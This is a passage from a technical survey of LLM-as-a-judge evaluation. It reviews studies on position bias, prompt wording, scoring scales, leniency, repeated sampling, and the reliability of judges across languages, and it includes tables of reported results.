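They also reduced contradictions among comparisons by replacing the strict rule described earlier, under which a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. Instead, they added up the probabilities of each result over both orders and chose the most likely result. With Llama 3.1 70B, the share of five-response sets that contained a contradiction fell from 15.22% to 4.40%.

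Most of the original contradictions involved ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. That pattern may not be an error, because a judge that can detect only differences of 5 or more will give those verdicts if the three answers deserve 78, 75 and 72. A method that breaks ties will remove these contradictions whether or not its new verdicts are right. Llama 3.1 70B's agreement with the correct verdicts rose only from 80.4% to 81.6%, although the weakest judge, Llama 3.2 3B, improved from 72.1% to 78.9%.

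SAGE includes a similar check. The answer that GPT-5-Chat scored higher also won the comparison 77.7% of the time on the easy version, but only 41.5% of the time on the hard version. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most stable judge in the order swaps, were lower, at 68.5% and 32.5%. Feng and colleagues attribute the disagreement to poorly calibrated scores. Tied scores may also have contributed, since they are likely when one model wrote all the answers.

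### Which inconsistencies matter

Brocai and Becker argue that these tests give too much weight to pairs that are nearly equal. Even a good judge will often reverse its verdict on such pairs, with little harm to the ranking.

The researchers tested six small models as judges on two sets of 200 texts. One set was school texts that teachers had compared for readability, and the other was student essays with human scores. Each judge compared pairs of texts in both orders, and the researchers ranked the texts from its verdicts. The table shows how often three of the judges gave the same verdict in both orders on the school texts, and how well their rankings matched the teachers'.

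| Judge | All pairs | Closest quarter of pairs | Furthest quarter | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 80% | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 78% | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 22% | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |

Gemma 3 4B had a severe position bias. Whenever swapping the two texts changed its verdict, it had picked the first text both times. Yet its ranking was about as accurate as GPT-5.4-nano's. The reversed verdicts counted as ties, and its verdicts on very different texts were stable often enough to produce a reasonable ranking. GPT-5.4-mini was hardly more consistent than GPT-5.4-nano overall, but it was more consistent on the pairs that differed most and ranked the texts much better.

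Six judges, each tested on two sets of texts, gave 12 results. Consistency on the furthest pairs had a correlation of 0.897 with ranking accuracy. The correlation was 0.559 for all pairs, which wasn't statistically significant, and 0.245 for the closest pairs. But 12 results are too few to detect a moderate relationship reliably, so consistency across all pairs may still be somewhat informative about ranking accuracy.

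Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 judges, those whose verdicts conflicted more often between the two orders also made more errors on two benchmarks with known answers. The correlations were 0.80 on LLMBar's misleading pairs and 0.89 on RewardBench 2. The judges ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate. Overall consistency may therefore help separate strong judges from weak ones but be less useful for choosing among judges of similar ability. The benchmarks measured whether judges picked the right answer, whereas Brocai and Becker measured how well judges ranked a whole set of texts.

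Brocai and Becker used only small judges and educational texts, so their result may not hold for leading models or chatbot answers. Close pairs also matter more when all the systems in a ranking are similar in quality.

Their preferred measure also needs human ratings to establish which texts are far apart, so it loses the main advantage of testing a judge against itself. Using answers from models of very different ability, as in the easy version of SAGE, might avoid the need for these ratings.

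### When a judge is consistently wrong

Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts each time they were run on the same prompts, with a repeat reliability above 0.95. These two also had the largest position biases of the 21 judges. A judge that always picked the first text would be perfectly consistent on repeated prompts, and its bias would show only when the order of the texts was swapped.

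A judge with other biases can pass all four tests. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer text. It will make the same choice on every run and in either order. Its preferences can't form a cycle, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, A is longer than C. If its scores rise with length, they will agree with its comparisons. Researchers have to edit the texts or check the judge's verdicts against an outside standard to discover that it is measuring length instead of quality.

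## Experiments that vary the prompt

If a new prompt makes a judge score every essay one point lower, its scores will match human ratings better if the old ones were a point too high, and worse if they were about right. The scores change by the same amount in both cases, so only human ratings or known answers can show which prompt is better.

In October 2026, Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested ten recent reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated about 1,000 short sentences for how positive or how toxic they were. Each sentence already had 10 to 15 human ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

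The researchers wrote three prompts for each task. The shortest gave only the task and the scale. The second added fuller instructions and three examples, and the longest also described every score, listed steps to follow and gave more examples. They paired each prompt with each of four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 with decimals, and 0 to 100), then converted all scores to the 1-to-7 scale. With ten models, this made 120 versions of the judge per task.

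On average, a judge's mean score was only 0.11 points from the human mean, but errors in opposite directions cancel out in that figure. VADER, a simple program that rates sentiment from a word list, had a mean only 0.05 points from the human one, yet it was off by 1.18 points on a typical sentence. The judges were off by 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity on a typical sentence.

The table shows how far a judge's mean score moved, on average, when one choice changed and the others stayed the same.

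| What changed | Sentiment | Toxicity | Toxicity, without the −3 to 3 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Level of detail | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Model | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The choice of model mattered more than any other factor for sentiment, and also for toxicity when the −3 to 3 scale was excluded. That scale caused the largest shift in the study, 0.93 points for one judge. Without it, the largest shift from a change of scale was 0.29 points.

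Vaugrante and Hagendorff suspect that the judges took 0 to mean "neutral". On this scale a harmless sentence should get −3, the lowest toxicity score. If a judge gives it 0 because nothing is wrong with it, the score converts to 4, which the human raters' instructions defined as "moderately toxic". The longest prompt, which explained each score, largely fixed the problem.

More detailed prompts also brought toxicity ratings closer to human ratings. The error on a typical sentence fell from 0.68 points with the shortest prompt to 0.50 with the longest, while sentiment ratings hardly improved. People disagree more about what is toxic than about what is positive, so a definition helps a judge more with toxicity. The examples also had scores based on the human ratings, which showed the judge how these raters used the scale.

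### Stricter but not more accurate

The same ten models also checked answers to 600 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many subjects. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and an answer by Gemini 3.1 Pro, and decided whether Gemini's answer was right. Average accuracy was 96.5%. This may be slightly too high, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct whenever at least 90% of the judge versions agreed, so a mistake shared by nearly all of them would have counted as correct.

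Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer rather than rejecting a right one. Leniency was 28.9 percentage points lower with the longest prompt than with the shortest. The counts below, calculated from their percentages, cover 12,000 verdicts per prompt.

| Prompt | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | All errors | Leniency |
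|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 330 | 76 | 406 | 81.3% |
| With four examples | 283 | 103 | 386 | 73.3% |
| Longest | 249 | 226 | 475 | 52.4% |

With the longest prompt, the judges accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers but rejected three times as many right ones, so they made more errors overall. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an extreme case. Its leniency fell from 82.6% to 28.9% only because it rejected 54 right answers instead of 4. It actually accepted slightly more wrong answers, 22 instead of 19.

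The longest prompt added detail and also changed what counts as correct. Under it, the judge had to check the reasoning even when the final answer matched, and to reject an answer with any part missing. This prompt might suit a developer who wants to catch flawed reasoning, but not one who cares only about the final answer.

Leniency varied even more between models, from 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The Gemini judge was also the least accurate, at 94.1%. It may have favoured the answers because a related model wrote them.

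### Which scale to use

In the sentence ratings, the 0-to-1 and 0-to-100 scales gave slightly smaller errors than the 1-to-7 scale. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items from six benchmarks. Each rater used all three scales in the table.

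| Scale | Agreement between judges and people (intraclass correlation) | Average gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 11.1% |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 12.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 11.5% |

The average gap differed between the best and worst scales by about 1% of the scale, or 0.06 points on a scale from 0 to 5. The ranking of the scales also depended on the task. For chatbot answers from MT-Bench, 0 to 10 was best, although that result is based on only 25 items.

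The weak overall result for the 0-to-10 scale may be due more to the human raters than to the models. The models agreed with each other slightly better on that scale than on the other two. But the six male raters agreed with each other less on it, with an intraclass correlation of 0.836 compared with 0.904 on the 0-to-5 scale. The six female raters were equally consistent on both.

Differences in method could explain why the two studies favour different scales. Li and colleagues compared judges with people who used the same scale, so changing the scale could affect both sets of ratings. Vaugrante and Hagendorff always compared judges with the same human ratings from 1 to 7. On that scale, their judges had to give whole numbers, while the human standard was an average such as 4.4. Such a judge would miss 4.4 by at least 0.4 points, but could come much closer on a scale from 0 to 100. Li and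 colleagues allowed fractions on every scale, which removes most of the wider scale's advantage.

The tasks and models differed too. One study had reasoning models judge short sentences, while the other had models judge a mix of texts, including summaries and chatbot answers, without reasoning first. The only scale both studies used was 0 to 100, and it did fairly well in each.

Changing the scale can also change which texts a judge prefers. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and measured how closely they agreed across the three scales. The average intraclass correlation was 0.949 for toxicity but 0.740 for MT-Bench answers. If one study scores chatbots from 0 to 5 and another from 0 to 100, converting the numbers won't make the results fully comparable.

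### The same request in different words

A judge's verdict can change when the prompt is reworded, but it can also change when the same prompt is run again, so a test has to separate the two effects. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) ran each prompt twice and a reworded version twice. For example, they asked whether a statement is "factually correct" in one prompt and whether it is "accurate" in another.

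Claude Haiku 4.5 gave a summary the same coherence score 99.8% of the time when it was given the same prompt twice, but only 79.2% of the time when the wording changed, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The table shows the average drop for up to 24 judges per task, excluding those that often gave different answers to an identical prompt.

| Task | Format | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary, 1 to 5 | Single score | 18.1 points |
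| The same scores, reduced to high or low | Single score | 7.4 points |
| Whether a statement is true | Single label | 5.7 points |
| Which chatbot answer people preferred | Comparison | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant | Comparison | 3.4 points |

Most of the instability in the coherence scores came from having five options instead of two. With more options, a judge has more chances to switch between neighbouring scores, and most changes were by one point. When every task has two options, the single-output tasks are only slightly less stable than the comparisons. The tasks used different texts, so this isn't a fair test of the two formats.

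Many of the judges came from the same developers, so their results aren't independent. After allowing for this, Bellibatlu and colleagues could show a loss of more than 2 points, their threshold for a meaningful effect, only for coherence and factual accuracy. Bigger models weren't reliably more stable. Among three Qwen3 models, the 32-billion-parameter version lost more agreement on relevance than the 14-billion one. The test included no OpenAI models.

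Random variation can hide the effect of wording. When Claude Haiku 4.5 ran inside an agent program that gave it 50 items at a time, rewording the prompt appeared to lower agreement on coherence scores by only 12.4 points, instead of 20.6. But agreement had less room to fall, because the judge now repeated its score only 68.4% of the time even when the prompt was identical.

This kind of test is also easy to get wrong. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense in which the correct text always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked perfectly stable. One of its prompts also swapped the meanings of the two answers, which made judges look less consistent than they were.

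JudgeSense measures only whether a verdict stays the same, so it doesn't show which wording is better. A developer could write two or three versions of a prompt and compare the verdicts from each with a small set of human ratings. Without such ratings, the developer can still see how much the results depend on the wording.

### Position bias in single scores

Position bias may affect single-output scoring too, even though there is no second text. A rubric that lists five scores with descriptions is like a multiple-choice question, and a judge may favour an option because of its place in the list. For example, the scores of a judge that tends to pick the last option will lean towards 5 if the rubric runs from 1 to 5, and towards 1 if the order is reversed.

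*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having six open models score each text ten times, with the options in a different order each time. Every score appeared twice in each of the five places. A judge that relied only on the descriptions might give a text a 4 every time, and so pick each place in two of the ten prompts, or 20% of the time. The table shows how often four of the judges picked the first and last places when they scored news summaries.

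| Judge | First option | Last option |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.5% | 31.4% |

The direction of the bias depends on the model, so a developer can't correct for it without testing the judge. Telling the judges to ignore the order made almost no difference. Adding two worked examples, one at each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third.

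The researchers also checked whether the order affects which text scores highest. For each request, the judge scored four candidate texts ten times with the usual order and once with each of the ten orders. The text with the highest average score differed between the two methods on 15% to 41% of requests, depending on the judge and the dataset.

Position bias can't explain all of these changes. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no preference for any position, yet its top choice changed on 21% to 38% of requests. The judges ran at a temperature of 0, so repeating one prompt ten times gave nearly the same whole-number score each time, which probably left many ties. Scores from different orders vary more, so averaging them can break those ties.

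Averaging over different orders raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset. The gains were mainly for judges with a strong bias, and the largest was 0.083. Random orders worked about as well as carefully balanced ones. On average, three orders gave 70% of the benefit of ten, while repeating the usual order ten times gave only 8%.

When one prompt had the judge score several criteria, such as coherence and fluency, a criterion's average score also depended on its place in the list. With Qwen3.5-9B as the judge, moving one criterion changed that criterion's average score by 0.80 points on a five-point scale.

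### One criterion at a time

A developer can avoid that problem by using a separate prompt for each criterion. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, tested this with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The judges scored student essays and checked whether chatbot answers followed instructions. The human ratings stayed the same, and only the judges' rubric changed.

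To evaluate the chatbot answers, the judges went through a list of yes-or-no questions about each requirement. GPT-4o's judgments had a Kendall's tau of only 0.167 with people's when all the questions were in one prompt, but 0.464 when each question had its own prompt. Llama improved almost as much. Both models had answered "yes" too often when the questions were together. Separate prompts helped less with essays, and for a few criteria they made GPT-4o's scores slightly worse.

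When the researchers then added background information and three scored essays (one good, one average and one poor), GPT-4o agreed better with people on all 13 essay criteria. For instance, its tau for word choice in one set of essays rose from 0.452 to 0.554. Llama's results were mixed, and its agreement fell significantly on three criteria. Examples made little difference to either model on the yes-or-no questions. Those examples used different questions from the ones the judge had to answer, whereas the sample essays were on the same topic as the essays it scored.

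Breaking a broad judgment into narrow ones didn't reliably help. GPT-4o's overall scores for the chatbot answers had a tau of 0.536 with people's overall scores, higher than the 0.464 for its separate yes-or-no answers. The two figures use different human ratings, and yes-or-no answers produce many more ties, so the difference doesn't prove that overall scores are better. But separate prompts multiply the number of calls, and this result is no evidence that they improve agreement.

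### Reasoning, criteria and examples

Researchers have also proposed more elaborate procedures, such as having several copies of a judge debate an answer. *REIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared 15 procedures on 25 open models. In each of 1,030 pairs of answers, the judges had to pick the one that people said followed the instruction better. The table shows the average accuracy of some procedures.

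| Procedure | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pick the better answer directly | 66.2% |
| Give reasons first | 65.6% |
| Give reasons first, nine times, and take the majority verdict | 66.2% |
| Write criteria for this request first | 67.1% |
| Write a reference answer first | 67.1% |
| Use a reference answer by GPT-4o | 67.7% |
| Analyse each answer in a separate prompt first (PRePair) | 67.9% |
| Debate between several roles, one round | 62.4% |
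| Compare the answers on several qualities in one prompt | 60.8% |

The best procedure beat the plain prompt by less than 2 points, and the debate did worse. GPT-4o scored 85.7% with the plain prompt but 81% to 83% with the prompts from three popular chatbot benchmarks. The choice of model mattered far more. Averaged over all 15 procedures, Llama 3.1 405B scored 84.2% and Gemma 2B scored 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

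Some procedures also raised accuracy on one kind of pair and lowered it on another. One that compared the answers on several qualities in separate prompts was the most accurate of the 15 on ordinary pairs. But on pairs where the worse answer looks more impressive, it scored 42.3%, compared with 53.5% for the plain prompt.

The models' ranking with the plain prompt was almost the same as their average ranking over all procedures (Spearman correlation 0.983). Vaugrante and Hagendorff found much less stable rankings. In their toxicity test, GLM-5.3 ranked first of ten models with four combinations of prompt and scale but ninth with two others. This is probably because their ten models were all good at the task, so tiny differences could reorder them, whereas the 25 models in *REIFE* ranged from very weak to strong.

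The results for reasoning depend on the model and the task. The models in *REIFE* were older, and most hadn't learned to reason at length. As the JudgeBench results showed, newer models judge hard problems much better when they reason first. But when Vaugrante and Hagendorff lowered their judges' reasoning effort, accuracy fell only from 96.5% to 96.4%. Those judges already had the correct answer, so they only had to compare it with the one under review. They also still did some reasoning on the low setting, so the test doesn't show how accurate they would be without reasoning.

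Adding one sentence to the prompt can make a judge more accurate. In their tests of GPT-5.4 on RewardBench 2, Lail and Markham added a criterion for each kind of request. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning and an accurate final answer. Overall accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7%. Accuracy rose by 12 points in mathematics but did not improve on formatting tasks.

Part of the benefit may come from telling the judge how the benchmark defines a good response. For safety, for example, the criterion was to reward refusals of harmful requests. Giving the judge this information is fair, since a developer usually knows what a good answer should do, but the gain will be smaller if the judge would have used that standard anyway.

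Adding one scored response to the prompt as an example raised accuracy by 1 to 2 points, and an example from a different kind of task worked about as well as one from the same kind. This suggests that the example helped the judge use the scale rather than understand the task. Once Lail and Markham averaged eight scores per response, the example gave no further benefit, but the added criterion still raised accuracy from 81.5% to 83.6%.

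### When repeated calls help

In Lail and Markham's tests, averaging eight scores raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 9.8 points, far more than adding a criterion or an example did. In *REIFE*, taking the majority of nine verdicts was only 0.6 points better than using a single verdict with reasoning. Much of GPT-5.4's gain may have come from breaking ties, which the judges in *REIFE* couldn't produce because they had to pick a winner each time.

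Smaller models gained more from averaging. With the added criterion and eight scores per response, GPT-5.4 mini matched the full GPT-5.4 with eight scores and no criterion, at about a quarter of the cost. But Lail and Markham found that combining everything, including the scored example and a second model, cost more and was slightly less accurate than using the criterion and eight scores alone.

Calling one judge repeatedly does not remove its bias, but different models may err in different directions, so their errors can partly cancel. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff averaged the ratings of three different models, whose prompts and scales could also differ, the gap between the judges' mean score and the human mean shrank by 37% for sentiment and 35% for toxicity. When all three models used the same prompt and scale, the gap shrank by 28% and 19%, and adding more models helped little.

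## Judging many languages without grading examples

A developer can put a Swahili reply into an English judge prompt and get a score without giving the judge any graded Swahili replies. This is called zero-shot judging because the judge works from instructions alone. It saves the most work in languages where human ratings are hard to get, but judge models have usually been trained on less text in those languages.

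### Why judging carries over between languages

A zero-shot judge has no graded examples of its task to learn from, but it has usually been trained on a lot of text in the language. Hindi news, books and conversations, for example, include polite, rude, clear and confused Hindi, even if none of it is graded. For a language with little text online, the model has much less to learn from, and a better prompt can't make up for that.

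The judge also has to apply an English criterion to Hindi text, which may be possible because models represent some meanings in a form that several languages share. In 2024, Wendler and colleagues examined the intermediate calculations of Llama 2 models during simple word tasks, such as translating a French word into Chinese. Partway through, the models favoured the English word for the answer, switching to Chinese only near the end. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and found some of the same internal features active each time. Both studies tested single words, so they don't show that a model applies a criterion such as coherence equally well in every language.

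More direct evidence comes from reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score text. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies in which reward models did well in languages they weren't trained in. One covered summaries and conversations, and the other started from English. But when Whitehouse and colleagues trained a judge only on English ratings and tested it on 47 language varieties, its results fell below the baseline. Two of their four criteria were local expressions and local facts, which English examples probably teach little about.

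### GEMBA and the first tests on translation

Kocmi and Federmann (2023) gave an early demonstration with GEMBA in *Large Language Models Are State-of-the-Art Evaluators of Translation Quality*. They reasoned that since GPT models could translate without special training, they might also be able to tell a good translation from a bad one.

The GEMBA prompt contains the names of the two languages, the source sentence, its translation, and an instruction to score the translation from 0 to 100. It can also include a human translation as a reference. To judge translations between another pair of languages, a developer only has to change the names and the texts.

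Kocmi and Federmann tested GEMBA on data from WMT, a yearly machine translation conference that also runs competitions. Professionals had marked the errors in translations from English into German, English into Russian and Chinese into English. The researchers averaged the scores for each translation system, then checked how often GEMBA ranked two systems in the same order as the human ratings.

| Method | Uses a reference translation | Pairs of systems in the right order |
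|---|---|---|
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | Yes | 89.8% |
| GEMBA with GPT-4 | No | 87.6% |
| MetricX XXL, the competition's winner | Yes | 85.0% |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 83.9% |
| COMETKiwi | No | 78.8% |
| BLEU | Yes | 70.8% |

With no graded translations in its prompt and no reference translation, GPT-4 judged translations better than the trained metrics did with a reference. The method worked only with strong models. GPT-3.5 models also did well, but two smaller GPT-3 models were close to guessing.

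GEMBA had no such lead on individual sentences. With a reference, its Kendall's tau with human ratings was 0.36 to 0.38, compared with 0.36 to 0.43 for MetricX XXL. Ties may be part of the reason: without a reference, GPT-4 gave about 60% of the translations a score of exactly 95. The scores often couldn't distinguish two translations of the same sentence, even though averages over many sentences could still distinguish two systems.

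All of these languages have plenty of text online. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested GEMBA without references on English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. The test used the judge's scores to decide which translations a person should review first. If one translation had a major error and another didn't, a strong judge rated the first as riskier about 92% of the time.

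A reviewer who read only the riskiest tenth of the translations would have found 47.3% of the translations with major errors. Some of the misses may have been unavoidable, because more than a tenth of the translations may have had major errors. The results also depended on how strong the judge model was. The translations were in English, so the judge had to understand Pali but didn't have to assess writing in it.

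### The same answer in different languages

A judge that works equally well in every language should give the same verdict on an answer and its translation. Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested this in 25 languages with five models, including GPT-4o and Aya Expanse, a model built for multilingual use. They used five datasets with matching content across languages, covering questions about a passage, mathematics, translation, conversation and summaries. The models judged only the correct answers supplied with each dataset.

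The researchers treated each language as a separate rater and calculated Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two raters. They describe the average as about 0.3, but the results they list for each model and dataset average 0.24 for yes-or-no verdicts and 0.17 for scores from 1 to 5.

This kappa measures consistency between languages, not correctness. A judge that made the same mistakes in every language would have a kappa of 1.

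Kappa can also be low because one label dominates. Every answer here was correct, so even a judge that is nearly always right can have a kappa close to 0. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026) saw this in their multilingual tests, where kappa fell towards 0 although raw agreement was substantial.

Fu and Liu's figures imply a raw agreement of about 0.96 between two languages. GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers about a passage, so chance agreement was 0.977² + 0.023², or about 0.955. The kappa of 0.14 adds 0.14 × 0.045, or about 0.006. The table repeats the calculation for two other cases.

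| Judge and task | Correct answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Same verdict in two languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, answers about a passage | 97.7% | 0.14 | 96% |
| GPT-4o, summaries | 65.6% | 0.54 | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translations | 53.6% | 0.15 | 58% |

The average kappa is a poor guide to how often a developer should expect a verdict to change between languages. GPT-4o had the highest kappa in the study, 0.54, yet its verdict on a summary changed between languages far more often than GPT-3.5's verdict on an answer about a passage. Llama's kappa of 0.15 was close to GPT-3.5's 0.14, but Llama's reflects a real problem, because Llama accepted only about half of the translations and often changed its verdict with the language.

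Verdicts in European languages tended to match the English verdicts best. On mathematics, one judge's verdicts in Telugu and English agreed about as often as chance would predict (a kappa of 0.002). Larger models weren't reliably more consistent than smaller ones from the same family, and Aya Expanse showed no clear benefit from its multilingual training.

Asking for an explanation along with the score helped somewhat. With a general rubric, it raised GPT-4o's kappa on answers about a passage from 0.25 to 0.32. A more detailed rubric didn't help. Fu and Liu also recommend taking a majority vote of three open models. The vote was more consistent than the worst of the three in eight of ten tests but beat the best in only two, so it is mainly useful to a developer who doesn't know which judge to choose.

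### Scores that are too high or too low

If a judge's scores shift with the language, a pass mark that works in English may be wrong in other languages. An early study, *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?* (Hada, Gumma and colleagues, 2023), compared GPT-4's scores with more than 20,000 human judgments of generated text and found that GPT-4 tended to score too high.

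GPT-4 also agreed with people less in some languages than in others. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the majority of three human raters was 0.97 for English text and 0.78 for Japanese. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.98 for English and 0.91 for Japanese.

The study covered nine languages, none of them low-resource, so it can't show how large the inflation is in languages the model handles poorly. GPT-4 had also written the texts, so its scores may be biased towards its own output. And people gave most texts the same few scores, which makes high agreement easy to reach.

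Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, separated the effect of language from that of text quality. They used pairs of better and worse responses to the same request, in English and in professional translations into 22 other languages. Four LLM judges and four reward models scored each response alone. On a scale from 1 to 5, the LLM judges' average scores differed by 0.4 to 0.5 points between languages, although the content was the same. Hindi and Hebrew scored highest, while Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text online generally received higher scores.

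The scores usually still put the better response first. For one reward model, the better response scored higher in 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones. But the scores differed so much between the two languages that, with a single pass mark for all languages, 23% of the English responses passed and 67% of the Ukrainian ones did. In one pair, the worse response scored −4.51 in English and failed, while its Ukrainian translation scored +3.57 and passed.

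Two other judges had the same problem. On responses to safety-related requests, GPT-4.1-mini's average score varied by 0.63 points between languages, and the share of responses above a shared pass mark varied by 20 percentage points. For Qwen3-32B, which reasoned before scoring, the figures were 1.28 points and 33 percentage points. A separate correction for each language reduced the gap in pass rates by 61% on average in the main tests.

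The prompts for the LLM judges were in the same language as the responses, so some of the judges' shift may come from the translated instructions. Translation can't explain the whole pattern, because the reward models received no instructions and showed it more clearly.

Zhou, Resck and colleagues suspected that models give higher scores when they are more uncertain about the text. Across languages, scores did rise with the models' uncertainty. But within a single language, conversational responses that were harder for the model to predict tended to score lower. The shift in scores between languages is probably due partly to uncertainty and partly to something specific to each language.

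Other studies have reported the opposite pattern, with lower scores for low-resource languages. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites several, including Fu and Liu's. The findings may conflict partly because the studies used different texts. A judge that reads a language poorly may miss both strengths and faults, and give most texts similar scores. This would lower the scores of Fu and Liu's correct answers and raise those of the worse responses in the other study.

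The languages also differ in how much text they have online. Hindi and Hebrew have less than French, but far more than Yoruba or Twi. Mehrabi and colleagues tested 18 low-resource African languages and found that neither English nor those languages consistently scored higher. Depending on the prompt, the average score for English ranged from 0.13 points below the average for those languages to 0.21 points above it.

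### Comparing and scoring in Indian languages

In *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on the same systems in ten Indian languages. Native speakers wrote 20 questions per language, ten about local culture and ten about health or finance, and 30 models supplied the answers. GPT-4 and three human raters then compared answers in pairs and also scored single answers on language quality, how well they did the task, and whether they contained made-up information.

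| Fleiss' kappa | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 with people | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4 with people, cultural questions | 0.44 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4 with people, health and finance | 0.55 | 0.37 |

The kappa was higher for comparison (0.49) than for single scores (0.31), but the difference may partly reflect the answer options, because kappa depends on how often raters use each option as well as on how often they agree. A comparison ends in A, B or a tie. The single scores were 0, 1 or 2 for two of the criteria and 0 or 1 for the third.

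Fleiss' kappa also ignores the order of the scores, so a 1 instead of a 2 is penalized as much as a 0 instead of a 2. Some comparisons were easy because the 30 models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o.

Agreement between people gives a better basis for judging the formats, since people used the same options on the same texts. GPT-4's kappa was 0.05 below theirs for comparison and 0.18 below for scoring. People agreed only slightly less when scoring, so the answer options alone can't explain most of GPT-4's drop from comparison to scoring. But the human kappa measures agreement between individuals, while GPT-4's measures agreement with their combined verdict, which is less noisy. This probably makes GPT-4 look better in both formats.

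When GPT-4 scored single answers, it missed made-up information and grammatical mistakes that people caught, and its scores were too high. Comparing two answers can hide this weakness. When people found made-up information in both answers, GPT-4 still picked a winner 87% of the time, compared with 53% for people. This may not matter to a developer who only wants to rank models, but it would mislead one who wants to know whether any of the answers is safe to show users.

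GPT-4's rankings of models also matched people's rankings better with comparison than with scoring, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.76 against 0.65. In Bengali, tau was 0.66 for comparison and 0.43 for scoring, but in Telugu, scoring did much better, at 0.91 against 0.70. These rankings cover only 12 to 20 models and 20 questions per language, so some of the variation between languages may be chance.

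### Scoring with a second response in view

*MENLO* tested a format between the two. Whitehouse and colleagues collected 6,423 pairs of chatbot responses in 47 language varieties, including several kinds of English, Spanish and Portuguese. Native speakers from the relevant region rated each response from 1 to 5 for fluency, tone, local tone or local facts. Their ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.84.

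The judges scored each response either alone or with the other response in the same prompt. In the second set-up, which the researchers call pairwise, the judge scored both responses instead of picking a winner, and the higher score implied a preference.

The table shows two measures. Score accuracy is the macro-F1, which gives all five scores equal weight, including the rare ones. Preference accuracy is how often the judge's two scores implied the same win, loss or tie as the human ratings.

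| Judge | Score accuracy, alone | Score accuracy, both in view | Preference accuracy, alone | Preference accuracy, both in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 32.2 | 38.5 | 41.7% | 59.2% |
| o3 | 26.5 | 35.4 | 45.1% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 27.9 | 37.5 | 37.4% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.1 | 35.5 | 40.5% | 57.1% |

Some of the gain in preference accuracy may come from having fewer ties, because a judge that sees both responses can deliberately give them different scores. But score accuracy rose too, so the second response also helped the judges score the first one correctly. Adding three graded example responses to the single-response prompt raised score accuracy for all eight judges in the study, but accuracy was still 5.5 points lower on average than with an ungraded second response.

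The human raters had also seen both responses when they gave their scores. A judge that sees both therefore follows the same procedure as the raters, which may explain part of its advantage.

Rubrics raised score accuracy by 4.3 points on average when the judge was given one response, but by only about 1 point when it was given two. The largest gain was GPT-4.1's, from 22.3 to 32.2. A judge seems to need a standard for comparison, which either a rubric or a second response can provide.

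Even so, the best of these judges matched the human preference only 59% of the time. Training on *MENLO*'s ratings raised a Llama 4 model's agreement from 56.3% to 62.6%. A smaller Qwen model with the same kind of training reached 82.1% in Turkish but only 37.9% in Bangladeshi Bengali. Each language variety had fewer than 40 test pairs, so these figures are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

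The judges' scores also overstated progress. Whitehouse and colleagues used one trained judge to improve a chatbot, then had another judge and native speakers rate the old and new versions in ten languages. The new version scored 0.86 points higher on the five-point scale when rated by the judge, but 0.36 points higher when rated by native speakers.

### When comparison doesn't help

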